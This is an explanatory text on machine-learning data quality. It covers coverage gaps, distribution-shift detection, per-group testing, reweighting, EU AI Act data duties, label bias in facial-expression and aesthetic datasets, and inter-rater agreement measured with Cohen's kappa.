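Checking one attribute at a time can miss combinations that are absent from the data. A dataset may have many photographs of older people and many of beaches, but none of older people on beaches.

*Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) describes a way to search for such gaps. Engineers choose the attributes and a threshold, the smallest acceptable number of examples. A program then looks for combinations of attribute values that fall below the threshold. If a group is too small, all its subgroups are too, so the program can skip them and report only the broadest groups that are too small. This shortcut matters because 15 yes-or-no attributes give about 14 million possible groups, counting those that leave some attributes unspecified. The researchers searched a million Airbnb listings with 15 attributes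 in under 100 seconds.

They also searched records of 6,889 people that the news organisation ProPublica had published while investigating software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The attributes were sex, age, race and marital status, and the threshold was 10. Each category met the threshold on its own, but the search found 65 gaps, 19 of them in combinations of just two attributes. The data included only two widowed Hispanic people, both of whom had offended repeatedly. A model could easily learn from them to predict that all widowed Hispanic people will reoffend.

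Asudeh and colleagues trained a model to predict reoffending and varied how many Hispanic women were in the training data. With none, its accuracy on 20 Hispanic women was below 50%. Accuracy rose as they added more, and the improvement slowed at around 40. Overall accuracy stayed at 76% throughout, so the problem wasn't visible in the average. With only 20 women in the test, each one changes the accuracy by 5 points, so the experiment is better evidence that the gap mattered than that 40 examples are enough. The researchers cite a rule of thumb of about 30 per group, and *Chameleon* (2024), a paper on filling gaps with generated examples, uses 50 as an example, but a harder task may need many more.

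Someone who knows the subject has to review the results, because some combinations missing from the data are also rare or absent in the world. Few teenagers, for example, have graduate degrees. *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (2026) found that some combinations missing from a bird dataset with 312 visual attributes may not exist in nature. It also found that balancing the number of examples per class left the pattern of gaps almost unchanged. Similarly, the photo app's data could include equal numbers of happy and unhappy people and still have no happy people in surgical masks.

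### Telling training data from real inputs

The checks so far only compare attributes that someone thought to record. The engineers can look for other differences with a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes. They mix equal numbers of training photographs and real inputs, label each one by its source, and train the classifier to tell the two sources apart. They then test it on photographs they kept out of its training.

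If the classifier does much better than chance, the two sets differ in some detectable way, as *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) explains. The difference may be harmless. For example, if the app compresses photographs when users post them, the classifier could identify the public ones by their compression alone. *Failing Loudly* (2018), which compares methods for detecting such differences, includes a detectable shift that did not reduce the model's accuracy. Engineers should therefore look at the real inputs that the classifier recognises most easily, label some of them and test the original model on those.

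A score near chance does not rule out a difference between the datasets, because the classifier may be too simple or have too few examples. In *Failing Loudly*, shifts that altered only 10% of the new inputs were hard to detect, but as few as 50 examples could be enough to detect shifts that altered half of the inputs.

Even the best possible classifier for telling real inputs from training data would score barely above chance if the only difference were a rare kind of input. Suppose 1% of real photographs are of a kind absent from the training data, and the other 99% have the same distribution as the training photographs. The classifier can recognise the 1% but can only guess on the rest, so its accuracy on an equal mix of real and training photographs is at most 50.5%. Its score would be the same even if the photo model were wrong on every photograph in that 1%.

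The classifier also receives only inputs, so it can't detect when a smile should be labelled differently in private photographs. Only labelled examples from the target population would show this.

### Testing each group separately

An overall test score can hide a group's errors. If a model is right on 97% of the cases in a group that makes up 95% of the data, and on 70% of the cases in the remaining 5%, its overall accuracy is

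$$0.95 \times 97\% + 0.05 \times 70\% \approx 95.7\%.$$

To find the 70%, the engineers have to test the small group separately, and they need enough of its cases. For an accuracy $a$ and a margin of error $m$, the usual formula at 95% confidence is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times a(1-a)}{m^2} = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{0.05^2} \approx 320.$$

The engineers would therefore need about 320 cases from the small group to estimate its error rate to within 5 percentage points. If they draw test cases at random from the whole population, they need about 6,500 to get that many. They need far fewer test cases if they can tell which group each case belongs to and draw from each group separately.

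The photo app's test set has 100,000 photographs, but only about 10 are from hospitals. At 70% accuracy, the margin of error on 10 photographs would be about 28 points. A larger test set of public photographs would hardly help, since only 100 of the million public photographs are from hospitals, so the company has to look for more hospital photographs in the albums.

*Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) includes a checklist that recommends reporting results for rare cases separately. The checklist also warns that if a test set contains extra rare cases, its overall score should not be treated as the score for the general population. To estimate the population score, engineers have to weight each group's result by its share of the target population.

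Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. If a company calculates 95% margins of error for 100 groups, about five groups' true error rates will fall outside their margins by chance. If one small group's result is surprisingly bad, the company should test more cases from that group before redesigning the model.

### Collecting more data or reweighting it

The most direct way to fix a gap is to collect the missing cases. One new example can fill several gaps at once, so Asudeh and colleagues also wrote a program that looks for a short list of cases to collect. For the reoffending data, it found five profiles that would fill all the realistic gaps in pairs of attributes. One was a widowed Hispanic person between 20 and 40.

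Generated examples are cheaper, but they can lack the variety of real ones, as the generated pictures of Indian cars did.

The other common repair is reweighting, which makes each example from an under-represented group count for more. Each example's weight is its group's share of the target divided by that group's share of the data. If a group is 20% of the target but 5% of the data, each of its examples gets a weight of $0.20 / 0.05 = 4$. Every other example gets a weight of $0.80 / 0.95 \approx 0.84$.

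Reweighting makes the data noisier, because a few examples now have a large influence. Hadfield and Konya give the formula for the effective sample size, as a fraction of the actual size $n$:

$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n} = \frac{1}{\sum_i q_i^2 / p_i} = \frac{1}{0.20^2/0.05 + 0.80^2/0.95} \approx 0.68.$$

After reweighting, 1,000 examples give estimates about as precise as 680 from a sample with the right proportions. This figure accounts for the extra noise but not the selection error in Meng's formula. Having too few of a group reduces precision more than having too many. If the shares were reversed, with the group at 20% of the data and 5% of the target, the 1,000 examples would be equivalent to about 880.

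Engineers can also get weights from the classifier that separates training data from real inputs. If it gives a training photograph an 80% chance of being a real input, the photograph's weight is $0.8 / 0.2 = 4$. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) recommends checking that the classifier's probabilities are accurate and that the two sets contain similar cases.

Reweighting can't work without overlap. If a group has no examples in the data, there is nothing to reweight, and the formula would divide by zero. The model would have nothing to learn from about that group, whether it makes up 1% or 40% of the target population.

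Reweighting also can't correct differences that nobody recorded. Hospital photographs are 1% of the albums but 0.01% of the public photographs, so each public hospital photograph would get a weight of 100. If people mostly post pictures of newborn babies and keep pictures of illness private, the weighted data would contain the right share of hospital photographs, but most of those would still show newborns. The Household Pulse vaccination survey probably had the same problem, even though it corrected for education and race.

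The weights also depend on the chosen target population. *Weight a Minute* (2025), a study of reweighting medical results to apply to people with type 2 diabetes, compared several targets. Weighting towards all of a health system's patients, for instance, estimates something different from weighting towards only its diabetes patients.

### Planning and documenting a dataset

Hopkins and colleagues propose making these checks part of data collection from the start. They interviewed 24 people with machine-learning experience at a large technology company, and nearly all said it was hard to know in advance which characteristics would matter. The researchers then built a dashboard with three steps. Before collection, the team writes down what it expects the data to contain. During collection, the dashboard compares the expected shares with the actual ones. After training, it identifies examples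 unfamiliar to the model.

They tried this on a model that uses a phone's motion sensors to detect how someone holds the phone while typing. They recruited 33 people in three rounds, using the dashboard to decide whom to look for next, and recorded 1,455 typing sessions. Then they trained models on datasets of equal size, some with every group and some with one group left out. Models trained without a group did worse on that group. A model trained without examples of people typing with the left hand while lying on their right side did worse than random guessing on that position. Models trained on the varied data were more accurate overall, and their accuracy varied less between groups.

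This is good evidence that variety can matter more than size, since the datasets were the same size. It is weaker evidence for the dashboard, because no other team collected data for the same task without it. The unfamiliarity scores also needed human review. Data from an Asian woman with small hands and a large phone scored as high as badly distorted recordings, so automatically deleting unfamiliar examples would have removed data from people like her.

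Documentation passes this information on to the next users of the data. In a datasheet, a dataset's makers answer questions about how they created it, including whether it is a sample of something larger and how they checked that it was representative. Google PAIR recommends looking for a similar summary, called a Data Card, before reusing a dataset.

Hopkins and colleagues describe documentation of this kind as widely adopted. One of the conferences that Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard studied required it, and all 108 dataset papers there described their sampling, but ten still called their data representative without giving a reason. Published research contains little about how companies document their private data. Documentation also usually appears when a dataset is finished, so it may help users notice a gap without helping the makers fill it.

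### The duty in the EU AI Act

The European Union legally requires some of these checks for high-risk AI systems, which include AI in certain regulated products and uses such as remote biometric identification. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, training and test data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative", and as complete and error-free as possible for the intended purpose. Developers must also look for gaps and account for the place and setting where people will use the system. The article gives no number for "sufficiently", so developers must justify their own choice of groups and thresholds.

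The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set its start date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. Annex III includes emotion recognition, so the photo app's "happy" feature might fall under it.

### Privacy and contested categories

To test how well a system works for each group, a company has to know who belongs to which group. Recording people's ethnicity or health creates a risk that the information will leak or be used against them. EU law allows companies to use such data to detect and correct bias only under strict conditions, listed in *Article 4a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The company must be unable to do this adequately with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep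 it from other parties and delete it once the bias is corrected. The National Law Review reported that when lawmakers proposed allowing this use for more kinds of AI system, the EU's data-protection bodies asked in January 2026 that it remain limited to what is strictly necessary.

The categories are also open to dispute. Chasalow and Levy note that any claim about representativeness treats some people as interchangeable, and that these groupings are approximate and reflect values. In the reoffending data, everyone who was not African American, Caucasian or Hispanic was in "other races". When trained without examples from that category, the model was 39% accurate for the women in it and 59% accurate for the men, but the label doesn't show which people the model misclassified.

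These are good reasons to record less, but leaving out group attributes would hide errors without removing them. Without them, the experiment with Hispanic women would have produced only the overall accuracy of 76%. A company can often limit the risk by recording sensitive attributes only for a test sample, with people's consent and in their own words. It can also use attributes closer to the cause of the error. Skin tone, lighting and face coverings may explain more than race does about the errors of a model that reads faces, and hand size may matter more than ethnicity for a model that detects how people hold a phone.

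## Why people label the same thing differently: happiness and beauty

A dataset can contain representative photographs and still have labels that don't mean what its makers think. Jetpac, which made automated travel guides to cities, had this problem when it wanted a model to pick out good photographs. Its training pictures came from the same sources as the pictures the model would later sort, mostly Facebook and Instagram, so the sample was not the main difficulty.

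Warden (2018), in *Why you need to improve your training data*, describes how Jetpac first asked hired raters to mark photographs they considered "Good". The raters picked many photographs of smiling people, which test users found uninspiring in a mock-up of Jetpac's guides. The team then asked the raters whether each photograph made them want to visit the place in it. The new labels were much better, but the raters, who lived in South-East Asia, loved photographs of conferences where people in suits drank wine in large hotels. Jetpac's intended users in the United States found these pictures depressing.

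In the end, the six people on the team rated more than two million photographs themselves. At two seconds a picture, that would take each of them about 185 hours. They had first chosen pictures for some sample guides, shown these to test users and adjusted their criteria until the reactions were good. The labels therefore reflected the team's taste, checked against test users' reactions.

Nationality alone doesn't explain the high ratings for conference pictures. RedMonk's *On Gratitude and Machine Learning*, by an American in Jetpac's target market, describes a time when business travel seemed an unattainable dream. Earlier in their career, the writer would probably have rated the conferences as highly as the hired raters did. Jetpac might have had the same problem with some American raters.

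### Five sources of bad labels

Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications on label quality and interviewed ten people who had worked on labelling projects. They distinguish five sources of problems, which need different remedies. The examples in this table come from the invented photo app.

| Source | What goes wrong | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The rater doesn't follow the instructions | A tired rater clicks "happy" for a sobbing child | Retrain the rater, give feedback or stop using their labels |
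| Ambiguity | The instructions don't settle the answer | Nobody has said whether a polite smile counts as happy | Improve the instructions or the choice of labels |
| Impossibility | The data doesn't contain the answer | The person is facing away from the camera | Prepare the data differently or leave the item out |
| Subjectivity | The answer depends on the rater's values, beliefs or opinions | One rater finds a desert beautiful and another finds it dull | Improve the instructions or the choice of labels |
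| Rater identity | The rater isn't one of the people whose judgement the task calls for | A language model scores beauty in place of the app's users | Choose different raters |

All five causes can look the same in the data, so it is easy to pick the wrong remedy. Harvey and colleagues cite a study of labelling managers who blamed widespread disagreement on careless work, rejected the labels and refused to pay the raters. If the instructions were ambiguous, new raters would have disagreed too.

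Warden gives an example of ambiguity that looked like error. A team couldn't understand why its image model did badly on jaguars. When the engineers plotted the training pictures by similarity, the "jaguar" pictures formed two separate groups, one of which was Jaguar cars. The raters had mislabelled them because the instructions and the labelling screen were confusing. The team fixed both and removed the cars, and the model became much more accurate on jaguars.

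At Jetpac, the word "Good" was ambiguous. The problem with the conference pictures had more to do with who the raters were. They had honestly said where they would like to travel, but Jetpac needed to know where its American users would. Jetpac could have trained the raters to guess those users' preferences, but the labels would then have measured how well the raters guessed.

Better instructions are similarly limited when the labels are subjective. The photo company could tell its raters to give every desert at least a 7 for beauty. Their scores would agree more closely but would reflect the company's taste instead of the raters'.

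### Unclear pictures and different concepts

Two people may label a face differently because the face is unclear, in which case each is unsure and might answer differently tomorrow. They may also disagree about a clear face because they mean different things by "happy", and then both can be confident and consistent. For example, one rater may be certain that the crying bride is happy because it is her wedding, while another is certain that a person in tears doesn't count as happy.

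In *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes using cartoon faces with eight adjustable features, such as the curve of the mouth. They asked 253 people to make a face look as happy, as sad or as ambiguous as possible. Each person adjusted one feature and the next person continued from there, so the final faces combined many people's ideas. Another 684 people used sliders to rate 1,028 of the faces for happiness, sadness and four other emotions.

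As expected, people disagreed more about how positive or negative a face looked when it was ambiguous (an average distance of 0.88 between two people's ratings) than when it was happy (0.72). But their ratings of how happy a face looked varied more for the happy faces than for the ambiguous ones. They also agreed more on how sad a happy face looked (a standard deviation of 0.46) than on how happy it looked (0.59). Liu and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to agree on what a concept excludes than on what it includes.

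The experiment measured degrees of happiness, so it probably overstates the problem for a yes-or-no label. Two people can put the slider in different places and still both click "happy". Researchers would also need to have the same people rate the same faces again to confirm that their concepts of happiness differ consistently over time. Still, the results suggest that the photo company can't remove all disagreement by throwing out blurry or half-hidden faces.

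### Does the same smile get the same label?

Raters who label a face "happy" may be reporting a visible smile, judging how the person feels, or guessing from the occasion, such as a birthday party. Many face datasets don't record which they meant. If raters also use different standards for different groups of people, a model can learn those standards.

Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, tested whether "happy" labels depend on the gender of the person pictured. Annotators might label more women than men as happy because more of the women in the dataset are smiling, so Chen and Joo needed to compare similar expressions. They used the Facial Action Coding System, which describes expressions as combinations of muscle movements called action units. In that system, happiness combines action unit 6, which raises the cheeks and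 narrows the eyes, and action unit 12, which pulls up the corners of the lips.

Chen and Joo count labels as unbiased if faces with the same two movements are equally likely to get the label "happy", whether they belong to men or women:

$$P(\text{happy} \mid \text{AU6}, \text{AU12}, \text{man}) = P(\text{happy} \mid \text{AU6}, \text{AU12}, \text{woman}).$$

They detected the movements with a program called OpenFace. They checked it on 24,600 photographs in which trained people had already marked the movements. It was about 86% accurate for the cheeks and 89% for the lips, with almost no difference between men and women.

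They then examined two collections of photographs taken in laboratories (KDEF and CFD) and three collections scraped from the web (ExpW, RAF-DB and AffectNet). People had labelled part of AffectNet, and a model trained on their labels had labelled the rest. The table gives the share of faces labelled "happy" among those in which OpenFace found both movements.

| Dataset | Source | Men | Women | Difference (points) |
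|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDEF | Laboratory | 83.8% | 77.1% | −6.7 (not significant) |
| CFD | Laboratory | 88.4% | 89.0% | +0.6 (not significant) |
| ExpW | Web | 80.1% | 87.0% | +6.9 |
| RAF-DB | Web | 80.8% | 90.5% | +9.7 |
| AffectNet, labelled by people | Web | 77.8% | 86.0% | +8.2 |
| AffectNet, labelled by a model | Web | 90.7% | 93.4% | +2.7 |

When OpenFace found only the lip movement, the difference grew to 10.7 points in ExpW and 11.7 in the human-labelled part of AffectNet. The difference between men and women remained in the model-labelled part, where it was smaller for full smiles but larger for faces with neither movement (8.5 points, compared with 3.9 for the human labels).

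For anger, the difference was reversed. In all the web datasets, men were more likely than women to be labelled "angry" when their faces showed the same movements. Younger people were generally more likely than older people to be labelled "happy". Chen and Joo found no consistent difference by race, but the datasets contained mostly young and white people, so this is weak evidence that none exists.

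To see what a model learns from such labels, the researchers trained one on ExpW and tested it on laboratory photographs, chosen so that 36.3% of both the men and the women were happy. The model classified 39.2% of the women and 33.4% of the men as happy. The researchers then changed some of ExpW's labels so that men and women with the same facial movements had the same share of "happy" labels. A model trained on the changed data classified 36.6% of the women and 36.0% of the men as happy.

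### How much of the difference comes from the raters?

Chen and Joo argue that the remaining differences in the web datasets must come from the labels, because OpenFace is equally accurate for men and women. But equal accuracy doesn't rule out OpenFace as the source of the differences. Suppose it is right 88% of the time for everyone, and 60% of the women and 40% of the men in a dataset are smiling. Then 92% of the women it marks as smiling really are, compared with only 83% of the men. A fair rater would therefore label a larger share of those women as happy, and the difference would be about as large as those in the table.

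Women may well have smiled more often than men in the web photographs. OpenFace's scores on the 24,600 test photographs imply that it correctly found raised lip corners in about 37% of the women's pictures and 28% of the men's. In KDEF, a laboratory collection, every person posed every expression, so men and women smiled equally often. This balance could partly explain why the laboratory collections showed no clear bias.

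The laboratory collections are also small. In the CFD photographs where OpenFace found only the lip movement, women were 10.4 percentage points more likely than men to be labeled "happy". That is as large as the difference in ExpW, but CFD had too few such photographs to rule out chance.

The experiment with changed labels has a similar weakness. Chen and Joo trained the second model on equal numbers of men and women for each combination of movements, so they changed the mix of photographs as well as the labels. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from each change.

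Other evidence suggests that raters treat men and women differently. Chen and Joo cite psychological research in which observers saw women's faces as happier than men's even when the smiles were equally strong. They also tried four existing methods for reducing bias, many of which address a skewed sample rather than skewed labels. Without correction, the model's average difference between women and men was 5.9 points, and with these methods it ranged from 2.9 to 7.6. Chen and Joo's own method, which trains a model to treat faces alike if they show the same muscle movements, reduced it to 0.6 points. The results varied a good deal between training runs. It seems likely that the raters were biased, but the table probably isn't an accurate measure of how much.

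### A smile is not a feeling

Even a perfect detector of muscle movements would only show whether raters label smiles consistently, not whether the people in the photographs were happy.

Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) argue in *Faking It Isn't Making It* that research on faces often confuses what people feel with what observers see. Some studies ask how accurately observers recognise a person's emotion, but use photographs of people who were only posing. In the KDEF collection, for example, people were told which emotion to show. Researchers can use such photographs to measure whether observers agree about a face, but not whether they are right about the person's feelings, because those feelings are unknown.

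People can smile without feeling happy because they have some voluntary control over their faces. Dawel and colleagues describe patients with one kind of neurological damage who can smile on request but don't smile when something pleasant happens. Patients with another kind can't smile on request but do smile when something pleasant happens. Most people use the voluntary and spontaneous systems together, and may smile to be polite or to hide anger at their boss.

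Studies have found a fairly weak link between people's emotions and their facial expressions. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* (2021) cites a combined analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, which found an average correlation of 0.31 between an emotion and its expected expression. When people felt an emotion, they showed the expected expression only about 22% of the time. These averages cover six emotions, so the figures for happiness alone could be higher.

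Other researchers see more consistency. In *Semantic Spaces, Big Data, and AI in Emotion Science*, Cowen describes a study of 16 kinds of facial expression in 6 million videos from 144 countries. The links between expressions and the situations in which they occurred were 70% the same across 12 regions of the world. In another study, researchers recorded 45,231 reactions to short videos, and the participants' faces predicted at least 12 dimensions of what they said they felt. Cowen founded Hume AI, which develops software for recognising emotional expressions, and so has a commercial interest in the question.

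These findings are compatible, because a weak link between faces and feelings can be clear across millions of videos and still be of little use for judging one photograph. Cowen also accepts that the same expression can occur in very different situations, such as when musicians playing sentimental passages look as if they are in pain. The software in the video study had learned its labels from people's impressions of faces, and it labeled anyone wearing sunglasses as proud, so the researchers threw away many of its results.

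Some happy feelings don't produce a smile. *More than just smiling* (2026) examined the expressions that go with 22 positive emotions. Five, including admiration, had no particular expression. Nine had expressions for which smiling was not distinctive. For example, people raised their eyebrows and chins for both gratitude and relief. Only eight had distinctive expressions that included a smile, and one of those was schadenfreude, pleasure at someone else's misfortune. If the photo app looked for smiles, it would miss many pleasant moments and include some unkind ones.

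Culture matters too, though perhaps less than one might expect. Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, reviewed 21 studies and concluded that people around the world express emotions in largely the same ways. For example, athletes from many countries reacted similarly to winning and losing at the 2004 Olympics. But in an older experiment, Japanese students watching stressful films smiled to hide their feelings when a high-status experimenter was in the room, while American students' expressions did not change.

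The way researchers ask for labels also affects how much people seem to agree. Gallant and colleagues note that observers agree more, and differ less between cultures, when they choose from a fixed list of emotions than when they use their own words. People also tend to be better at recognising expressions from their own culture. The photo app's raters have only two choices, "happy" and "not happy", so their agreement may hide different interpretations.

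The company could avoid some of these problems by asking a narrower question, such as "Is this person smiling?" To learn how the people in the photographs felt, it has to ask them.

### Whose idea of beauty?

Labels for beauty are harder to check than labels for happiness, because there is no list of muscle movements to compare them with. Developers have still trained models to score pictures for beauty, and have used the scores to help choose which pictures other models learn from.

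The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, one of these models, is supposed to predict how much people would like a picture, on a scale from 1 to 10. LAION, a non-profit organisation that publishes training data, used it to select pictures from a collection of 5.86 billion. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of its image generator Stable Diffusion on the selected pictures. Researchers also use the predictor to judge the quality of generated images.

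Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, investigated how LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, had built the predictor. Its training scores came from three datasets:

| | AVA | Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 255,530 | 146,372 | 26,730 |
| Source of images | Photography contest website | AI image generator | Web pictures |
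| Raters | Members of the website | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 AI enthusiasts |
| Median ratings per image | 201 | 1 | 1 |
| What a score measures | Quality relative to a contest's theme | Liking for the picture itself | Liking for the picture itself |

Images in AVA, a dataset published in 2012, have about 210 ratings each on average, while most images in the other two datasets have only one. If a single rating typically differs from an image's true average by 1.5 points, the average of 210 ratings would be off by about 0.1 points.

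A model that learns from enough pictures can cope with random variation of this kind, but it can't correct for a taste that the raters share. In the Simulacra dataset, the 50 most active people supplied 87.4% of the ratings, and the documentation warns that they were mostly AI developers and enthusiasts who leaned towards fantasy and "nerdy" pictures. Schuhmann also relied on personal taste to decide how much weight to give each dataset. He described the predictor as ongoing work and invited others to improve it.

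The three datasets also measure different things. AVA came from a website where members vote on how good a picture is for a themed contest, such as one on skyscapes, so a 7 in one contest doesn't mean the same as a 7 in another. AVA's makers found that pictures in contests with unpleasant themes, such as fear, tended to get lower scores. The predictor learned from the scores without the themes, so it could have learned that frightening pictures are ugly, even if voters thought they were excellent pictures of fear.

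AVA's makers kept the full spread of votes for each picture and noticed that the pictures people disagreed about were often unconventional. The predictor's training used only the average. If half the voters give a photograph a 3 and half give it a 9, it has the same average as one that everybody gives a 6.

### What passes the threshold

Researchers often treat pictures that score at least 6.5 as high quality. LAION's selection contains about 1.2 billion pictures with scores of at least 4.5, of which about 625,000 reach 6.5. Taylor and colleagues compared the captions of pictures above and below 6.5. Captions that mention women were more common above that score than expected by chance, while captions that mention men or LGBTQ+ people were less common. Mentions of Christians, Hindus and Buddhists were also over-represented, and mentions of Jews and Muslims under-represented.

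These comparisons don't prove that the predictor responds to a person's gender or religion. More than half of the pictures above the threshold came from 25 websites, including several where independent artists and photographers display their work. Pictures of women may be more common on those websites, or may more often be in a style the predictor scores highly. Whatever the reason, a developer who uses the threshold changes the mix of people in the pictures.

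Taylor and colleagues then had the predictor score 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher, including 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. None of the museum's 6,191 images of art from Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas scored that high, and neither did any of its 13,054 images of Islamic art.

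Taylor and colleagues see a preference for Western and Japanese art, but the type of object also seems to matter a lot. None of the 30,011 Greek and Roman images passed either, and that department had the lowest median score in the museum. Only one of the 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative arts passed. A photograph of a vase in a museum is very different from the contest photographs in AVA, so the predictor may be unreliable for such images.

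A test on paintings avoids most of this problem. In WikiArt, a collection of 81,444 mainly Western artworks, the predictor gave a score of 6.5 or higher to 208 of 214 pictures by Edouard Cortès, who painted realistic scenes of French cities. It scored one of Pablo Picasso's 762 pictures that high, and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the predictor is better described as a measure of photographic realism.

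The raters' tastes and the large share of photographs in the training data are both plausible causes of this preference. Separating their effects would require collecting scores for the same pictures from different raters and retraining the predictor.

### Shared and private taste

If people mostly found the same things beautiful, it would matter less who the raters were. One way to set out the question is to write the score that rater $j$ gives to picture $i$ as

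$$y_{ij} = q_i + b_j + t_{ij} + e_{ij}.$$

Here $q_i$ is the picture's average appeal, $b_j$ is how generously the rater scores pictures in general, $t_{ij}$ is the rater's own liking for this particular picture, and $e_{ij}$ is chance, such as the rater's mood. Shared taste is the variation in $q$, and private taste is the variation in $t$. Averaging the scores of many raters gives a good estimate of $q$ for the group they come from, but does not measure how large $t$ is. Separating private taste from chance requires the same people to score the same pictures more than once.

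Goree, Khoo and Crandall tested how well average scores represent individuals in *Correct for Whom?* (2023). They showed 165 people pairs of pictures from AADB, a dataset with published beauty scores. Each person said which picture they enjoyed more, or that they enjoyed both, enjoyed neither or found the two too different to compare. Comparing pictures removes the effect of $b$, because a generous rater still has to choose.

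Goree and colleagues used the published scores to predict whether each person would prefer the left picture, the right picture or neither. The predictions were correct 42.7% of the time on average, compared with about a third for random guessing. Accuracy for individuals ranged from 29% to 57.5%, and for 12 people it was worse than guessing. Goree and colleagues then calculated new scores from the participants' own choices, but even these matched some people's choices only 50% of the time and others' 79%.

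It was also hard to predict whose taste the published scores would fit. Age, gender, race, education and first language had no significant effect, and all the factors the researchers tried, including the content of the pictures, together explained only 2.3% of the variation. People agreed more about nature photographs and less about pictures with military content. One participant explained, "I always pick the dogs", while others looked at composition and lighting.

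The researchers also adapted a model to each person using 20 of that person's choices. Predictions of their other choices got better for some people and worse for others. Average accuracy hardly changed, but the differences in accuracy between people roughly doubled.

The study probably exaggerates how much of taste is private. AADB's raters had judged the aesthetics of single pictures, while the new participants said what they enjoyed, so some of the disagreement comes from the change of question. Most participants also came from a mailing list at one American university, which makes the lack of demographic effects less convincing. And people largely agreed about some pictures. For one pair, more than 80% preferred one picture and only 5% preferred the other. The results show that an average can be a poor guide to an individual's preferences, but they don't give a percentage split between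 shared and private taste.

*When Algorithms Approach Subjective Problems, Who Are They Correct For?* connects this to a dispute in philosophy. Immanuel Kant held that people would agree about beauty if they set aside their personal interests. On that view, averaging many ratings removes the influence of those interests and leaves the true judgement. Feminist philosophers reply that supposedly neutral standards of taste have tended to match the tastes of educated European men. Goree and colleagues take their results to support the critics, because the published scores suited some people much better than others, but they couldn't identify a social group that the scores favoured.

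### When raters agree and are still wrong

In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) count happiness, age and gender among the visible qualities of a face on which people broadly agree. They compared human ratings of 1,004 computer-generated faces with the output of 43 CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with text from the web. At least 30 people had rated each face for 34 qualities, from hair colour to trustworthiness.

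The more consistently people judged a quality, the more closely the models matched their judgements, with a correlation between 0.72 and 0.76 depending on the family of models. For "happy", models trained on about 2 billion captioned pictures had an average correlation of 0.88 with the human ratings, the highest of all 34 qualities. Even models trained on 80 million pictures reached 0.76. The faces were computer-generated, so the models and the raters could only have agreed about how happy a face looked, not about how a real person felt.

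The models trained on the most data were also better at reproducing a human prejudice. Nobody can see from a photograph whether a person is trustworthy, yet for "trustworthy" the correlation with human ratings was 0.36 in models trained on 2 billion pictures, compared with about zero in those trained on 80 million (−0.06) and 400 million (0.04).

A shared mistake of this kind can do more harm than disagreement. Suppose three raters each mislabel 20% of photographs as happy or not happy. A majority vote is wrong only 10.4% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 20% of the time if they all misjudge the same photographs, even with 300 raters. The company would also have no warning, because the raters would agree on every photograph.

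Efforts to increase agreement can make labels less valid. One person Harvey and colleagues interviewed had labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. The team labelled longer passages instead of single sentences so that raters would agree more often. But if a lawyer made the same remark about a woman's sex life three times in one passage, the data recorded it only once, although the repetition could have influenced a jury.

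## Measuring whether raters share a meaning

To find out whether raters mean the same thing by "happy", the photo company can start by having two people label the same photographs independently. The share of photographs on which they choose the same label is the raw agreement, $p_o$. This can be high even if the raters ignore the photographs. If each clicks "happy" on a random 90% of the photographs, they will agree on about $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$.

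### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, compares the raw agreement with what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater used each label as often as they actually did, but assigned the labels at random. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

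Suppose two raters, Ana and Ben, label 100 photographs and agree on 85 of them. Kappa depends on how many of the photographs are happy:

| | Mostly happy set | Evenly mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose "happy" | 80 | 43 |
| Both choose "not happy" | 5 | 42 |
| Only Ana chooses "happy" | 7 | 7 |
| Only Ben chooses "happy" | 8 | 8 |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 78% | 50% |
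| Kappa | 0.31 | 0.70 |

In the mostly happy set, Ana labels 87 photographs "happy" and Ben labels 88, so

$$p_e = 0.87 \times 0.88 + 0.13 \times 0.12 = 0.7812, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.7812}{1 - 0.7812} \approx 0.31.$$

In the evenly mixed set, Ana labels 50 "happy" and Ben labels 51. Chance agreement is then $0.50 \times 0.51 + 0.50 \times 0.49 = 0.50$, and kappa is $0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70$.

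The difference comes from how far Ana and Ben could exceed chance agreement. When nearly every photograph is happy, random clicking gives 78% agreement, so they can beat chance by at most 22 percentage points, and they beat it by 7. In the mixed set, they could beat chance by at most 50 points, and they beat it by 35.

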